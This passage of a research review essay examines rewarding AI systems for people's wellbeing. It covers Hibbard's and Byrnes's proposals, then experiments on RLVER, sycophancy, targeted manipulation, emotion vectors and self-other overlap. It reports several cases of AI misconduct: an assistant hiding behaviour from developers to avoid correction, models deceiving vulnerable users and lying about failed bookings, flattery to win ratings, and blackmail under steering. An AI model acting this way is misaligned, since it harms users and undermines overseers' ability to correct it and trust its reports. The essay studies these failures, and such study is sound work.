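Judging his state of mind requires finding the right concept in the assistant's learned world model, which is the grounding problem again. Hibbard suggests that designers could describe the concept in words, pictures or sounds and let a program look for a match, but accepts that the agent may fail if nothing matches. The world model also has to be accurate. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry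 their hair with it.

*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes judging outcomes by people's present values, so that an AI would have no reason to alter people. One AI would observe people and build a model of each one, without acting in the world. A second AI would predict possible futures and use the model of each person as they are today to rate them between 0 and 1. It would give extra weight to raising the lowest ratings. Only people alive at the start would count, so the AI would gain nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

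Hibbard acknowledges that the modelled person only looks at a future without living in it, and that people's values aren't consistent enough to form a proper utility function. Values also change for good reasons, so Hibbard thought the AI should update its models periodically, but saw risks in that too. If the widower came to want solitude after thinking it over, an AI that used his old values would keep sending him visitors, while one that used his new values would need to know whether he had been manipulated into them.

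Judging plans by today's estimator can also interfere with the correction that Silver and Sutton rely on. Suppose the assistant can only arrange visits or make the widower pose, and the developers are about to stop counting posed smiles. Today's estimator values posing at 4 and visits at 2. After the correction the assistant would switch to visits, which is a loss of 2 by today's estimator, so it has a reason to hide the posing from the developers. Judging plans this way therefore discourages the assistant from tampering with a good estimator, but also from letting developers repair a bad one. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) treats tampering and a badly specified reward as separate problems, each with its own remedies.

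### Giving AI human-like social drives

People could fool themselves in some of the same ways, yet few drug their friends to make them look happy. Byrnes has therefore looked to human drives for a better reward. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) assumes that someone has worked out how to build an AI that learns as the brain does, and discusses what reward to give it. Engineers might look inside the trained AI for its concepts of human feelings and label them, which the genome can't do. They could also leave out spite by making the friend-or-enemy signal always positive.

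Byrnes expects that an AI with only sympathy reward would make everyone as blissful as possible, perhaps on heroin drips, whether they wanted it or not. In people, approval reward counters this tendency by making them proud of being honest, following norms and respecting what others want. Byrnes was undecided in 2025 about giving AI approval reward, but now tentatively includes it.

An AI could get approval by brainwashing people into adoring it. Byrnes presents a dialogue about this risk between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest mainly because they might get caught, which would not restrain an AI that could always get away with lying. The optimist answers that people also want to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't brainwash. Byrnes hates the idea of lying even to someone who wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered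 by annoying people with an honest disagreement. He concludes that pride in living up to such standards can survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires it in the right way.

The pessimist also worries that sympathy would win in the end, and that the AI would slowly shift society's norms until people accepted the heroin drips. The optimist thinks an AI with foresight would notice this and object. The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of sympathy reward should work, since a very strong one overrides every other motive and a very weak one has no effect. As the pessimist says, that argument isn't conclusive, and nobody knows what the right strength would be.

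Byrnes's favourite plan is to build an AI that hates being confused, takes pride in working out what is true, and tells people what it has found instead of acting on its own. He expects this to fail, but thinks the other plans he knows of are worse.

One unsolved problem is whether to keep updating the AI's sense of what is good. If updates continue, as they would with Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward, the AI will eventually find situations in which the labels no longer match what people meant by them. If updates stop, as they would with LeCun's frozen module, the AI's concepts will change until the old labels lose their meaning. Byrnes leans towards continuing the updates and relying on the AI's foresight to protect what it values.

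One reader proposed a similar AI that would predict where a change to itself would lead before accepting it, and would also have some motive to defer to people. Such an AI could reject a change because it would lead to torture. It would be judging the future by today's standards, so those standards would have to be reasonably good to start with.

Another reader doubted that engineers could remove spite and keep sympathy, because the same processes may produce both. Byrnes had similarly noted in a footnote that leaving out any major human emotion might disrupt the brief simulations of other people's feelings that sympathy depends on.

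In the longest exchange, a reader argued that a sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept a small, certain payment for cooperating instead of gambling on taking over, whatever else it wanted. Byrnes replied that the same caution would lead it to flatter people. If it gets $500 when people like its advice on preventing a disaster, flattering advice that won't work earns the money for certain, while honest advice might not, because people may not want to hear it. The reader agreed that this was a flaw but thought people could avoid it by letting a trusted AI act without asking them to approve each plan. Byrnes answered that an AI free to act on its own could take what it wanted, so people's payments would no longer give it a reason to cooperate.

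## Language models trained on users' feelings

Chatbots already learn from feedback, and flattery can make that feedback more favorable. The debate about rewarding an AI for people's happiness can therefore draw on real systems as well as thought experiments.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, and then to imitate examples of good replies. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train to predict which of two replies people will prefer. Developers can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. A thumbs-up is already a crude estimate of welfare, because people who got the help they needed are more likely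 to press it than people who didn't. But users press it within seconds, so it can miss harm from bad advice that may take months to appear.

### A simulated user's mood as the reward

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent used an explicit estimate of the user's feelings to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to hold supportive conversations with simulated users.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, plays each user. It is given a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model being trained, DeepSeek-V3 works out how the reply would make the character feel, updates the character's mood score, which ranges from 0 to 100, and answers in that mood. The conversation ends when the character has achieved its goal, when the score reaches 0, or after ten turns.

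**reward = mood score at the end of the conversation / 100**

The best version of the trained model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Its reward was the welfare estimate, or zero if it got the format wrong. These are its results before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support: score out of 100 | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support: conversations reaching the top mood score | 2% | 42% |
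| Emotional support: conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Everyday chat: score out of 100 | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Writing code | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The small model's score for emotional support rose sharply, coming close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the benchmark at the time with 82.4. The small model's other abilities hardly changed.

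The model clearly learned to please DeepSeek-V3's characters. The test doesn't show whether it would help real people, because DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the training reward and the test scores, and no real person took part in either. Wang and colleagues note that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with a standard questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of how empathetic individual replies are. These correlations are a good reason to use the scores to compare models, but a weaker reason to train on them, since training also favours any reply that the simulator overrates.

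During training, the model came to praise users much more and explore their feelings more often. It still rarely gave advice, though the characters began to react better when it did. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and point out that the model didn't earn its scores just by writing longer replies. But it could still have raised them with short, empty compliments. Someone with an eviction notice may also need advice more than praise.

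The team also tried a stricter simulator, whose characters were more reserved and accepted 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. The model trained with it did worse than the one trained with the easier characters, both on the usual test, where it scored 66.4, and on a test with the stricter characters (44.7 against 59.6). Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved characters give a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, developers may be tempted to train on simulated users who are easier to please than real ones.

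### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users reward bad replies. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What tended to please the user | What the model learned to do |
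|---|---|---|
| A therapy-style talk about a temptation such as drugs | Support for giving in | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with software that fails | No mention of the failure | Say the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | Having done it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Questions about politics | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

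The model had already received safety training and mostly behaved well at first, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

This is not very surprising when every user rewards the harm, since the researchers set up the ratings that way. In their more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users gave good ratings for encouragement to do something harmful. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else proper advice.

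Suppose that 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to honest advice, and the other 2 only to encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets all 100. When few users are vulnerable, a model therefore has no incentive to mislead the majority, but it can still gain by misleading the vulnerable few if it can identify them.

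The model told the groups apart using the background information that came with each conversation. For vulnerable users, this information implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model still learned to target them when the groups' background information differed in other ways instead.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round, but this made little difference even when it supplied up to 75% of the data. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the next round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying, but the model instead learned to ask questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which the filter caught less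 reliably.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the test results no longer differed from the original model's. This may be because the test questions lack the clues that trigger the harmful replies. Continued safety training improved the test scores but left most of the harm in place.

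The researchers also let a trained model reason in private before replying to therapy users. It almost always justified its harmful replies by citing the user's wellbeing, and sometimes added that it had to deceive them for their own good. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer. Still, a model can evidently talk about a user's welfare while its behaviour follows the ratings, so such talk is poor evidence of concern.

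All the users were simulated, because repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would be expensive and probably unethical. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions. They expect paid annotators to be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it.

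### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder example soon occurred in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control.

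Giving users' ratings more weight can change which reply earns the higher reward, even if the ratings and the main signal stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.1 to 6.2. If they count for half, the flattering reply scores higher, 7 to 6.5.

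Before OpenAI released the update, its automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' positive reaction and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

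OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early.

The episode partly supports Silver and Sutton's view that people can correct a bad reward while the harm is still small, since OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days. But the ratings meant to improve the model had helped cause the problem, and the trial users' approval had hidden it. The correction worked because OpenAI was willing to withdraw an update that people had seemed to like.

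It's unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal, because the update combined several changes. The account also includes no measurements of how users fared afterwards. Williams's team isolated the effect of the ratings by comparing a model before and after training, but only with invented users. The two sources are most convincing together, because Williams's experiments show that such ratings can produce this behaviour, and OpenAI's account shows that similar behaviour can get past a large company's checks.

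### Weeks of talking to a chatbot

To find out whether chatbots benefit people, researchers have to follow real users for longer than a conversation. The results so far are mixed.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish in a semester-long trial at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups, but significantly more steeply among people offered the app than in the control group. Resilience rose among those offered the app and stayed level in the control group. The analysis included everyone in the trial, however little they used the app, which makes it harder to attribute the benefit to the keenest users alone. The trial is good evidence that an AI product can help, though it doesn't show that rewarding a model for users' moods would have the same effect.

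*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found much less. For three weeks, one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day while another played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users reported a stronger desire for social contact after one and two weeks, but not after three. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have left them wanting more of it.

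Different measures of wellbeing can also conflict. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial with 981 participants. Those who had personal conversations with ChatGPT ended up lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but they were less emotionally dependent on it and showed less problematic use. An AI rewarded for reducing loneliness might therefore steer people away from personal conversations, while one rewarded for reducing dependence might steer people towards them.

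In the same trial, people who used a voice version did better on all three measures than people who typed. These comparisons adjust for how long people used ChatGPT, so they may miss some of the harm. If a voice made people talk for longer, and that made them lonelier, the adjustment would remove this effect from the comparison.

A chatbot's average effect may also matter less than who is using it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that effects can vary with people's personality, how much they see others, and whether they use a chatbot to cope with loneliness. Existing benchmarks don't capture these differences, but Williams's experiment suggests they should, because a model that does well on average may treat a few people very badly.

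The GPT-4o update is the clearest case here of people liking a chatbot that its developer judged bad for them, but nobody measured the harm. Researchers could test this better by training two versions of a model, one on immediate ratings and one on how users say they are doing months later. They could then randomly assign people to a version and compare how much people like each one with how lonely or dependent they become.

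### Whose emotion does the model represent?

A reward based on users' feelings comes from outside the model, but researchers have also looked inside models for something like a welfare estimate. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

Researchers had a language model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded its internal activity on those stories. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity whose strength they could measure when the model processed other text.

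The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user still claimed to feel great. Here the vector seems to reflect the user's danger rather than their feelings. That could help in judging welfare, but it also means that we can't simply read a user's mood from the vector.

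Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the emotions of the human and the AI assistant varied independently. They found one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for the emotions of the other participant. The two sets are nearly orthogonal, so a change in one has almost no effect on the other. This resembles the separation that Byrnes's theory requires between Zoe's feelings and the observer's feelings about her.

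The model uses the same patterns to represent the assistant's emotions during the assistant's turn and the user's during the user's turn, with no special set for its own character. These patterns also represent the emotions of two people in a story. The researchers found no sign of a lasting emotional state. Instead, the model seems to draw on earlier parts of the conversation when someone's feelings become relevant.

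These patterns affect what the model does. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made an earlier version of the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it less likely. The "loving" vector became more active just before the model replied to users in a range of moods, including one who called its last answer useless. However, neither result shows that the model treats a user's distress as bad and tries to avoid it. Researchers could test that by weakening the pattern for the other speaker's sadness and checking whether the model becomes less willing to give something up to help them.

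Other researchers doubt how much one can conclude from finding emotions inside a model. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers wherever it appears. The vectors reproduced much of the evidence, even for stories that never named the emotion. A story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" but still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left, and such words often occur near "desperate" in other texts.

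That is a good objection to treating the stories alone as evidence of a deeper concept. It is weaker against the Tylenol test, where only a number changed, and it doesn't explain why altering the vectors changes the model's behaviour.

A model may also represent an emotion without using it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of two Qwen2.5 models. Their emotion patterns contained a lot of information about whether a text was positive or negative, but that alone doesn't establish how the models made their own judgements. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) suggests that a model could learn in training to reply in a style that seems empathetic, without robustly representing how the user feels. A kind reply is therefore weak evidence that the model has estimated the user's welfare accurately.

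### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) instead trained models to represent themselves and others more similarly. They were inspired by theories that empathy depends on shared representations of oneself and others. They hope that a model that processes others' situations as if they were its own will have less reason to deceive them.

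The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed mainly in who was involved. In one prompt, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob wants to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to him. They compared the model's internal activity at one layer on the two prompts and adjusted the model to reduce the difference.

**loss = average of (activity for the self prompt − activity for the other prompt)²**

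Nothing in this loss rewards an honest answer. Unlike Bussmann's robot, the model doesn't need a program that swaps its position with somebody else's.

In the main test's story, a burglar named Bob asks the model which room holds an expensive item, which the model's character also wants to steal. Sending him to the room with the cheap item counts as deception. Two further tests used different stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room, and before training all three models were deceptive in nearly every run of both. The table shows the percentage of deceptive answers.

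| Model | Burglar, before | Burglar, after | Treasure hunt, after | Escape room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.3% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.4% | 0% | 6.6% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 0% | 0.5% |

Simply asking the models to be honest with Bob made almost no difference. After the training, Mistral's score on a general conversation test stayed about the same, while the larger models each lost between 0.4 and 0.5 points out of 10. All three could still usually say where Bob believed an object was when he had seen it somewhere else, so the training hadn't made them confuse his knowledge with their own. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception in a simple game where one agent can lure another into a trap.

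These effects are large, but the training prompts closely resemble the main test. A model could do well just by learning to name the room with the valuable item, whoever asks. The larger models' success in the treasure hunt and escape room suggests they learned something broader, although the honest answer in both was still to reveal where something valuable was.

It is also uncertain whether greater overlap caused the honesty. In Gemma, the researchers originally measured the difference between self and other by averaging over one type of layer, and it didn't change. They then found a reduction in another type of layer. The explanation may still be right, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the second measure beforehand.

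A model can also be honest without being concerned for anyone. Telling a burglar where the valuables are shows no particular interest in anyone's welfare. A better test of concern would involve someone whose wants or fears differ from the model's, because a model that treats that person as itself could give the wrong kind of help.

The effect might not last if the model kept learning. *Against empathy-by-default* argues that, in brains, sharing a representation doesn't by itself produce empathy. Making self and other look alike is like hiding the second feature in the hug example. If later training rewarded the model for keeping the valuable item, that would encourage it to relearn the distinction. A very capable AI would also know that it isn't Bob, and might deliberately undo the change.

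Supporters of the method can reply that it changes how a model processes a situation instead of rewarding good behaviour, which a model could fake. This is an advantage over training on thumbs-up ratings, but the method works only if the developers change the right representations. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which was partly inspired by this work, makes that criticism and calls the method mainly intuition-driven. It proposes a more general framework in which an AI would detect other agents without labels and reconstruct how they make decisions.

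The results from Claude suggest that the right representations may be hard to find. If another model also has one set of patterns for whoever is speaking and another for the other speaker, neither set consistently represents the model or the user. Training that merged the two sets might make it harder for the model to track whose distress it is dealing with, without changing its willingness to help.
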